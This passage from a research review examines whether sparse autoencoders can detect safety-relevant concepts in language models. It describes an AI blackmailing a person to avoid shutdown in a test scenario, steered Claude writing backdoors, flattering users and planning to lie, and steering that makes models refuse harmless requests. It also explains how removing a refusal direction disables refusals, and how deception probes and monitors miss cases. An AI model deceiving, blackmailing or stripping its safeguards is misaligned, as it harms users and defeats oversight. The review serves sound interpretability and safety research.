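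Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike, only one of which had an effect on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely they were to have the effect. On a scale where 0 means that the right latent always came first and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.457 when given the passages that most activated each latent. This standard evidence for what a latent means was almost useless for predicting which latent had an effect. Adding the tokens that each latent promotes improved the score only to 0.446. Adding information about the connected latents as well improved it to 0.355, which is still far from reliable. Ten groups are too few for precise figures.

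They also give an example related to AI risk, a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Several latents seemed to represent desperation, but only one of them led the model to blackmail the person when strengthened. Its connections suggested that it represented acting on desperation, while those of the others suggested that they represented merely discussing it. Someone who searched the descriptions for "desperation" and picked the wrong latent could have concluded that desperation plays no part in the behaviour.

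### Different dictionaries from the same data

If latents corresponded to the units in which a model computes, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

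SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their latents. SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Shared latents had higher interpretability scores on average, but many unshared latents were also interpretable. One unshared latent, with an interpretability score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A single SAE can therefore lack interpretable latents that another run would have found, so failing to find a target feature in one SAE is weak evidence that SAEs can't find it.

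The amount of instability depends on how the SAE is designed and trained. Overlap between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs, which use a penalty on activations, were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Huben's SAE was small and used ReLU, which may be why its ten seeds kept producing matches on the same Othello squares.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses. This is a problem for enumerative safety, which relies on checking every feature for safety and so needs a complete list. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* also questions whether this is a good strategy if models don't consist of such features.

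However, the unshared latents are partly reproducible as a group. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable latents pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time.

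Removing unstable latents also had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower frequency. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned parts of words in 39 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for stable ones. In this respect, stability is a better guide to importance than a good description.

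Stability across runs is a less helpful guide for rare targets. Unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues built more consistent dictionaries by pooling latents from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often, with almost no loss of explained variance. But a latent for something as rare as deception might appear in only a few runs, and this method would then discard it.

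## Safety-relevant and rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

The strongest early evidence that SAEs can find features related to AI risk came from Anthropic in May 2024. Its researchers had trained SAEs on a one-layer model the year before, but nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, and found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), bias and dangerous content. They also looked for some concepts they had listed in advance, and found no latent for many of them.

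### Three dictionaries and how the researchers searched them

The researchers trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer, where they expected abstract features. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and each SAE explained at least 65 percent of the variance. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens:

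| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

A latent that fires on one token in 100 million would fail this test about 90 percent of the time, even if it worked perfectly, so the count of alive latents may leave out some that detect very rare things.

No one could read through millions of latents, so Templeton and colleagues usually began with a prompt about the concept they wanted and looked at which latents were most active on a chosen token. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included a latent for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for famous landmarks. When the top latents reflected only punctuation or wording, as they often did, the researchers used several prompts and kept the latents that fired on all of them but not on a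 set of contrasting prompts. They had Claude write some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.

For insecure code, "Scaling Monosemanticity" trained a linear classifier on the latents, using programs labelled safe or vulnerable, to find the latents that separated the two. It also looked at latents whose directions were close to that of an interesting latent, and ranked latents by their estimated effect on the model's next word.

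The researchers reported the safety-relevant latents they found, but they did not publish a list of safety features chosen in advance that showed which ones they found and which they did not.

Templeton and colleagues also knew more about precision than about recall. For four simple latents, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text that activated each latent matched its description. Text that activated a latent strongly matched well, while text that activated it weakly was often about related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. They had trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. They gave no recall figure for the deception latents, which could miss cases, as the chess model's "pin detector" did.

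### What steering did

To test whether the latents affected the model, the researchers fixed one latent at a chosen value on every token, which they call clamping, left the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, and let the model continue. When they clamped the latent for insecure code to five times its highest activation in the training data, Claude wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a string and never released the memory. Clamping the backdoor latent led Claude to write a backdoor that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it.

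Other latents changed how Claude treated people. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that the saying was old. With the latent for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum, it called the user an unmatched genius. A latent for secrecy led Claude to plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. With a latent for scam emails at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a request for a million dollars that it would otherwise have refused to write.

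In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude can't erase text it has already read, but it answered that it had forgotten the word. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised this latent to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

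Templeton and colleagues use this case to argue for SAEs, since they would not have thought to look for an internal conflict feature. The case is weaker evidence that the feature could detect deception, because they noticed it on a single prompt where they already knew Claude's answer was false, and they did not measure how often it fires when Claude is honest.

The steering examples generally show that these latents can change behaviour in the expected direction. They are less informative about what the latents do in normal use, because the researchers usually had to push the latents well beyond their normal range. The researchers suspect this was necessary because they changed only one latent at a time, while related latents normally fire together. When they set a latent to around 100 times its normal maximum, the model usually produced nonsense.

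The researchers also compared steering with latents to a simple method that needs no SAE. They steered along the difference between the model's average activations on one or two examples with the concept and one or two without. In two of seven cases, this direction worked about as well as the latent. In the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent worked. But they had chosen all seven cases because steering with the latent had succeeded, so the comparison favours the latents. They note that directions from larger sets of examples might work as well as latents or better.

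The researchers wrote that they had found many latents that might be useful for safety, but had not shown that any of them was. They were not surprised that such latents existed, because a language model is trained on many stories about traitors, flatterers and killer robots. They were more interested in when the latents fire.

### London boroughs and the frequency threshold

The completeness test in the same paper is closer to Huben's search for board squares. The researchers gave Claude a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept or some part of it. The description "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but it would just pass with "especially" instead of "such as".

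Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs had a corresponding latent in the largest dictionary.

The 60 percent could be too high, because a latent passed if its description was right even if it missed most mentions of the borough, or too low, because a good latent failed if it was only the sixth most active. The test also doesn't establish that the model had a direction for each borough. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could specify New York City with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. The model might represent some boroughs in this way, and a probe on the raw activations would have helped to check. The test does show that a dictionary with 12 million working latents can lack a dedicated latent for something the model has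 information about.

To find out which concepts are likely to be missing, the researchers tested the names of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared in text similar to the training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

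In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was slightly below one over the number of alive latents:

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

The largest dictionary, with about 12 million alive latents, therefore had an even chance of including a concept mentioned roughly once in 12 million tokens. An even chance of including a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require about a billion alive latents, 83 times as many. If 65 percent of the latents were dead, as in the largest dictionary, the whole dictionary would need nearly 3 billion.

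Training an SAE takes computation proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues expect that the two numbers will have to grow in step, because an SAE probably needs a certain number of examples of each concept. On that assumption, 83 times as many latents would take nearly 7,000 times as much computation. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Finding the rest in every layer would take much more computation than training the model itself did, so they called for more efficient methods.

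The training loss explains why a dictionary learns common concepts first, and the researchers speculate that the exact form of the threshold comes from Zipf's law. Under Zipf's law, the *n*th most common item in a collection has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so if a dictionary learns the *N* most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*N*.

The rule covers only the chance that a concept has a latent, not how well that latent works. Some latents in a larger dictionary also represent finer versions of concepts that a smaller one already had. For example, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

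*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* tested SAEs for image models on pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. Latents from larger dictionaries matched people's labels better on ordinary pictures, but they tended to respond less reliably when only the attribute changed. Medium-sized dictionaries offered the best compromise. Nobody has run the same test on Claude's dictionaries, but a latent there that matches a label may also be tracking something that usually accompanies the labelled concept.

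### Is deception rare?

Deception is a common topic in novels, news reports, court cases and internet arguments, and it appears far more often than once in 12 million tokens. By that threshold, the largest dictionary should have latents for deception, and it has several. Templeton and colleagues list ten under "deception and social manipulation", with descriptions such as people misleading others and people lying about what they have done. One of the ten, however, is for text that expresses an opinion.

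The passages that activate these latents most strongly are mainly about people and companies. The latent for "treacherous turns" responded to a company that attracts users and later adds advertising. The latent for biding one's time responded to characters waiting for revenge. These examples don't show that the latents would fire when Claude itself deceives a user. The researchers also warn about this, distinguishing between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world".

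The SAEs' training data included none of the human-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic had trained Claude to behave as an assistant, so the model's own deception was absent from the data, not just rare. The SAEs could have learned about an assistant's conduct only from similar material in ordinary text, such as stories about robots or transcripts of older chatbots. The same gap affects searches for refusal.

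Suppose researchers added Claude's own answers to the training data. In an invented example, one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, each answer is 500 tokens long, and a feature for deceiving the user is active on ten tokens of each deceptive answer. If the SAE trained only on answers, the feature would be active on one token in 500,000, which is frequent enough for the largest dictionary. If answers made up 1 percent of the data, it would be active on one token in 50 million, and the dictionary would need about four times as many alive latents. Whether conduct is too rare to get a latent therefore depends a great deal on the data researchers choose. The threshold comes from the names of things such as elements and animals, so it may not apply to conduct.

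An SAE may not need a separate latent for deceiving if the model uses the same feature to read about deception and to deceive. Claude 3 Sonnet provides some evidence for this. Its latent for insecure code fired both on discussions of security flaws and on programs that contained them, and raising it made Claude write such programs. It also fired on pictures of people getting past security measures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues hope that an SAE trained on abstract discussions of a danger will also catch concrete cases. But in their examples of insecure code, Claude was reading programs, not choosing to deceive someone. The desperation latents that Goel and colleagues studied in Claude Haiku 4.5 give reason for doubt, since only one of them led to blackmail.

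A latent that fires on both discussion of a behavior and the behavior itself would also raise many false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 discusses deception and one in a million is deceptive, only about one in 1,000 of the latent's alarms would be for a deceptive answer. This could easily happen, as an experiment with simple questions shows. The researchers asked Claude questions like "How do you feel?" and looked for latents that did not fire on a question about the weather. One of the most active was for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They warn that this does not imply malicious goals, because Claude might use such a latent when explaining that it is trained to be harmless.

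### Training on chosen text

The missing latents may be absent because their concepts are rare in the SAEs' training data. If so, researchers can choose different data instead of building a dictionary with billions of latents. But Claude's training data was very similar to the SAEs' data, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from a concept's rarity in each. If Claude itself represents rare concepts poorly, choosing better data for the SAEs will help less.

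Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) proposed specialised SAEs for this purpose in *Decoding Dark Matter*. A researcher starts with a small sample of text about the subject, searches a large corpus for similar passages, and continues training an existing SAE on them. In a physics test with Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. At the same L0, the model predicted physics text better from the specialised SAE's reconstructions than from those of an SAE trained further on ordinary web text.

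They also replaced the usual average loss with a "tilted" one that gives the worst cases more weight:

$$\tilde{L}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

Here *L*ᵢ is the usual loss on input *i*, and *t* sets the strength of the tilt. If four inputs have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is about 3.7 at *t* = 1 and 4.9 at *t* = 10, approaching the largest loss as *t* grows. In a small test on children's stories, a strong tilt lowered the largest errors and slightly raised the average error. The latents also became broader, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as trading precise control for better recall. That trade may suit someone who wants to detect rare dangers.

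To see whether the specialised SAEs covered rare concepts, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. A larger share of the rare physics tokens appeared on at least one list for the specialised SAEs than for the SAE trained further on web text, and the tilted loss increased that share again. This is encouraging, but a latent that promotes a word may not fire reliably when the concept is present.

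They ran a practical test on short biographies. They trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to tell the professions apart. They then removed latents related to gender and tested the classifier on men and women from both professions. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0 percent with a general SAE and 88.5 percent with specialised ones, which were trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five sample biographies. When they also retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the difference almost vanished (89.0 against 89.5 percent). They used labelled data to help choose the latents, and gender is not a rare concept. The result therefore shows that specialised training can improve the latents for a chosen subject, but not that it can find something rare and hidden.

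Two studies from 2025 took the idea further. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens in total. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than the general ones from Gemma Scope. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for sensations of taste, whereas the examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. They infer this from how little of the activation remains unexplained, which is weak evidence about rare features. Checking for a list of diseases one by one would have been a better test.

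Further training on one subject can also damage what an SAE has already learned. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the first SAE unchanged and training a second one to rebuild its error, which is the difference between an activation and the first SAE's reconstruction of it. The two outputs are then added together. With only 1,024 extra latents on Qwen2.5 7B, explained variance rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry and from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian text, while performance on general text barely changed. Retraining the whole SAE on United Nations debates instead lowered its explained variance on general text from 0.72 to 0.52.

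Koriagin and colleagues did not test whether the new latents detect particular concepts. They also had a billion tokens for each subject, and nobody has a comparable collection of a model's own deceptive answers. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that their method could be used in future to detect deception, but it relies on retrieving training text from a corpus. Searching ordinary text for passages that resemble a deceptive answer would mostly find stories and discussions about deception, and training on these would produce more latents for deception as a topic. To get latents for deceptive behavior by a model, researchers would need many records of models deceiving people, which they could also use to train a probe.

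## Refusal and harmful requests

Examples of refusal are much easier to find than examples of a model's own deception, because developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and researchers have published large sets of such requests. Researchers can use these examples to compute a direction for refusal, or for the harmful intent of the request, and then check whether an SAE has latents for it.

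### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such a direction for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions from public safety tests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They recorded the activations on the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

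$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H} x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} x(t)$$

Here *H* is the set of harmful instructions, *S* is the set of harmless ones, and *x*(*t*) is the activation for instruction *t*. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, cancels out. This method, called difference in means, needs labelled examples, as a linear probe does, but doesn't require training a classifier.

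Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate for *r*. Arditi and colleagues used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that most reliably stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added. Removing the chosen direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they had refused before. When the researchers added it instead, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The models therefore use this direction, so an SAE that can't express it in a few latents has missed something that affects their behavior.

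### Web text or conversations

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had identical settings, with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from the web and elsewhere, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The two SAEs differed modestly on the usual measures. On conversations, the chat SAE explained 81 percent of the variance and the Pile SAE 75 percent, while on the Pile, the Pile SAE explained more.

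To see how each SAE represented refusal, they passed 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through it and took the difference in means of the reconstructions. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, this difference is a sum over latents:

$$\hat r = \sum_j \left(\bar z_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_j$$

where *z̄*ⱼ is the average activation of latent *j* and *d*ⱼ is its direction. The bracket shows how much each latent contributes. Kissane and colleagues kept the *k* latents with the largest contributions and fitted new weights to bring their sum as close as possible to the true refusal direction. A single latent from the chat SAE came so close that the Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better.

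The chat SAE's top latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the refusal. The Pile SAE's top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and its second-ranked latent fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent whose direction was closest to refusal responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". This latent seemed to represent harm as a topic, whereas the chat latent represented a harmful request that the model was about to refuse. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare. This explanation fits the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet.

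They also took the latent direction in each SAE closest to the refusal direction, removed it from the model, and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's latent prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, and removing the Pile SAE's latent worked less well than either.

The SAE's training text affected how well it reconstructed the refusal direction more than whether the model had chat training. An SAE trained on the base version of Qwen with conversations reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat version with the Pile. Even an SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, did better than the Pile SAE. These comparisons used one small model, the original ReLU design and a single SAE per dataset, so the exact counts of latents may not hold elsewhere.

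A later study of larger models got better results from SAEs trained on ordinary text. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained requests for help with crimes, while others contained incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities or harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were only 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the direction for safety refusals suppressed those refusals, but models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in several other sets.

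Joad and colleagues searched Gemma 2 9B's Gemma Scope SAEs for latents that fired more often on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. Adding up the contributions of the top-ranked latents gave directions whose average similarity to the original 11 directions was 0.85 to 0.97. Some latents recurred across the sets, while others were specific to topics such as legal disclaimers. The study used a much larger model than Kissane and colleagues did, and a different measure, so it does not show why these SAEs did better.

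Steering worked best with the average direction of about ten latents and was unstable with fewer. At the strength reported for Gemma, steering with the latents for safety refusals made the model refuse every request in the test, harmless or harmful. A small group of latents can therefore express refusal well, but this doesn't mean that any one of them reliably detects it.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

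A request can be harmful even if the model answers it, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose harmful intent as its target. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, wanted to know whether SAEs would help with a task that people care about for its own sake. They trained detectors on one collection of prompts and tested them on another:

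| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Internal chat data and prompts that only sound harmful |
| Jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) | Four types | Two other types |
| Rewrites that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; list synonyms |

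There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The rewrites matter because a detector that responds only to dangerous words would flag a harmless request to count the words in a bomb recipe.

The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it might learn accidental differences between the two training sets. A probe restricted to a few latents would be less likely to do so, and if those latents represented danger or violence, it should still work when the wording changed.

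On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the dense probe generalized better than probes on latents from Gemma Scope. Its AUROC was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. Probes on about five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they lost more accuracy than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones.

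Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, much like Kissane's Pile SAE. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on conversations and continued training the old ones on them. Each approach closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe. After this training, the best single latent sometimes performed nearly as well as the dense probe. Adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant further difference, so a shortage of relevant examples probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. However, they warn that their measurements may have been too noisy to show small effects.

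They also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of using only a few latents. The lost information mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Compared with a probe on the raw activations, these probes scored at most 0.0024 lower on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones they scored 0.048 lower with Gemma Scope and 0.039 lower with SAEs trained on conversations. A loss of 0.048 means that if the raw-activation probe scored a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one about once in 1,000 pairings, the probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions would do so about once in 20.

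SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best latents for separating Alpaca from HarmBench seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only Alpaca contained questions. Removing such differences improved the data for every method, so part of the dense probe's success is due to the SAE.

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority and turn to other work, including comparing models and studying models that are deliberately trained to deceive or that reason before answering. They based this on the probe results and on findings from other groups, which had reported poor results on steering and on removing knowledge from models. Among these groups, Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour,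 but thought the field had probably invested too much in them. Google continued to publish SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a later collection for the whole Gemma 3 family.

The dense probe's near-perfect score may not carry over to other prompts either. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful in an independent set. A threshold chosen on one dataset also failed on another, a problem that AUROC can't reveal.

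*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) shows how a change of wording can mislead a detector built on latents. Mei and Ma placed the same request in different contexts and formats and recorded which latents changed. Across 27 SAEs for eight language models, added context or a new format changed the latents more than small edits to words or punctuation did. They also trained safety classifiers on the latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for requests that a classifier judged correctly in their original form but misjudged in at least two of ten variants. Information about the latents that had shifted on other variants made these failures easier to predict, raising AUROC from 0.863 to 0.935 for Gemma and from 0.901 to 0.958 for Llama. The experiment tested only classifiers that read latents, so it does not show that probes on raw activations avoid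 the problem.

### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

Sparse autoencoders might do better on targets other than harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a headline had made the front page, whether an athlete played basketball and whether one sentence followed logically from another. For each task, they chose the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

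Researchers who try many probes and report only the best can make almost any method look good. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods for each task, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They then added SAE probes to the choices and measured whether the selected method did better on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

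SAE probes did not help on average in harder conditions either, when the researchers used as few as two training examples, made one class rare or flipped up to half the labels. Someone looking for a rare kind of misbehaviour would face these conditions. In eight further tests with changed inputs, such as translated text, ordinary logistic regression usually generalised better.

In one of these tests, a latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent's description was accurate for English text but did not indicate this limit.

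Earlier work at Anthropic had found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting questions about biological weapons. Those probes used each latent's highest activation in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the same approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent. But the ordinary probes were still using only one token, and once they could also use the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent. In a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they found a stronger alternative.

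Positive results in other studies don't necessarily contradict these. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that such studies differ in how they combine tokens, which latents they select and what they compare the SAE with.

Better SAE designs have made little difference so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) tested a newer design on the same 113 datasets. It improved only marginally on older SAEs there, though it clearly beat them on the probing tasks in SAEBench. This difference is a reason to be cautious about SAEBench's probing scores, which Korznikov and colleagues found can also stay high when dictionaries are partly random.

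### Questions a model can't answer

A search can also give a poor result when the dictionary has good latents but the training examples don't reveal them. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* when they looked for "answerability", meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They searched SAEs with 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2, using 2,000 questions about short passages, including some that the passages didn't answer.

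On similar questions, the best latents were right about 80 percent of the time and a linear probe about 90 percent. The researchers then tried other kinds of unanswerable question. One set contained equations with an undefined variable, and another asked for the age of either a well-known actor or someone with an invented name.

Neither the probe nor the sparse autoencoder latents generalised consistently. Some latents did as well as the probe on a second set of reading questions, and a few did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The probe's results on new domains varied a lot when Heindrich and colleagues trained it on different samples of the same data. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones.

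When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with more than 80 percent accuracy for every one, but often not the latent that the original passages had led them to. They conclude that good latents exist and that the standard search misses them. Their results could also mean that there is no general latent for answerability, since a latent for undefined variables would do well on the equations and one for famous people would do well on the celebrities. Someone who needed to detect a new kind of unanswerable question would not know which latent to trust.

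The main results also used each latent's value before the SAE applies its threshold. When values were taken after the threshold, fewer latents were useful because many were inactive, although some still generalised well. A monitor triggered by a latent activating would therefore have fewer good latents to choose from.

### Does the test concern SAEs or interpretability?

In the discussion of DeepMind's post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the team had drawn the wrong lesson from its probes. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, Marks would not necessarily expect a probe on a few latents to generalise much better than a dense one. In Marks's view, the experiment tested a claim about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. If that claim is false,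 the result counts against the usefulness of interpretability in general.

Marks accepted that some evidence was specific to SAEs, such as poor reconstructions and latents without a clear meaning. Marks suggested that a fairer test of interpretability would let people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of those latents.

Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind post, replied that the change in priorities was based on many results taken together. He would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had come close to the dense probe. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were bad. He thinks most good applications of SAEs are in discovery, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend the same view in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to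 Discover Unknowns*.

Marks is right about how sparse and dense probes compare on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can use almost any direction in the activations, so limiting a probe to a few latents helps only if the target is simple in terms of those latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. But a dense probe's success does not guarantee that it will generalise. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that when a model's activations represent more features than they have dimensions, a linear probe can fit familiar combinations of features and fail on new ones. The paper proposes improving the methods that recover sparse features instead of abandoning them for probes.

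But the objection doesn't apply to all of DeepMind's results. Single latents failed even on the training prompts, where they did not have to generalise. The loss from using reconstructions is also specific to SAEs, because a perfect SAE would lose nothing. In a synthetic test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, linear probes beat the best SAE even though every feature was a single direction, which also suggests that part of the gap comes from the SAEs themselves.

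Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a small version of the test that Marks considered fair. They took three tasks on which SAE probes had generalised badly and asked a language model, OpenAI's o1, to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved AUROC on unfamiliar inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. The gains were much smaller than the original losses. In the living-room task, even the obviously relevant latent failed on French, so choosing latents by their descriptions could not have solved the problem.

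Another commenter argued that the model might have its own concept of harmful intent, which nearly always, but not always, matches the benchmark's labels. An SAE that learned this concept would score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on those labels, even though the model's concept might better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

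The refusal experiments, unlike the harmful-intent ones, measured how changing the latents affected the model's answers. One latent from an SAE trained on conversations did as well as the refusal direction computed from labelled examples. But Kissane and colleagues chose that latent by comparing it with the refusal direction, so they still needed the labelled examples.

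## Lying and reasoning

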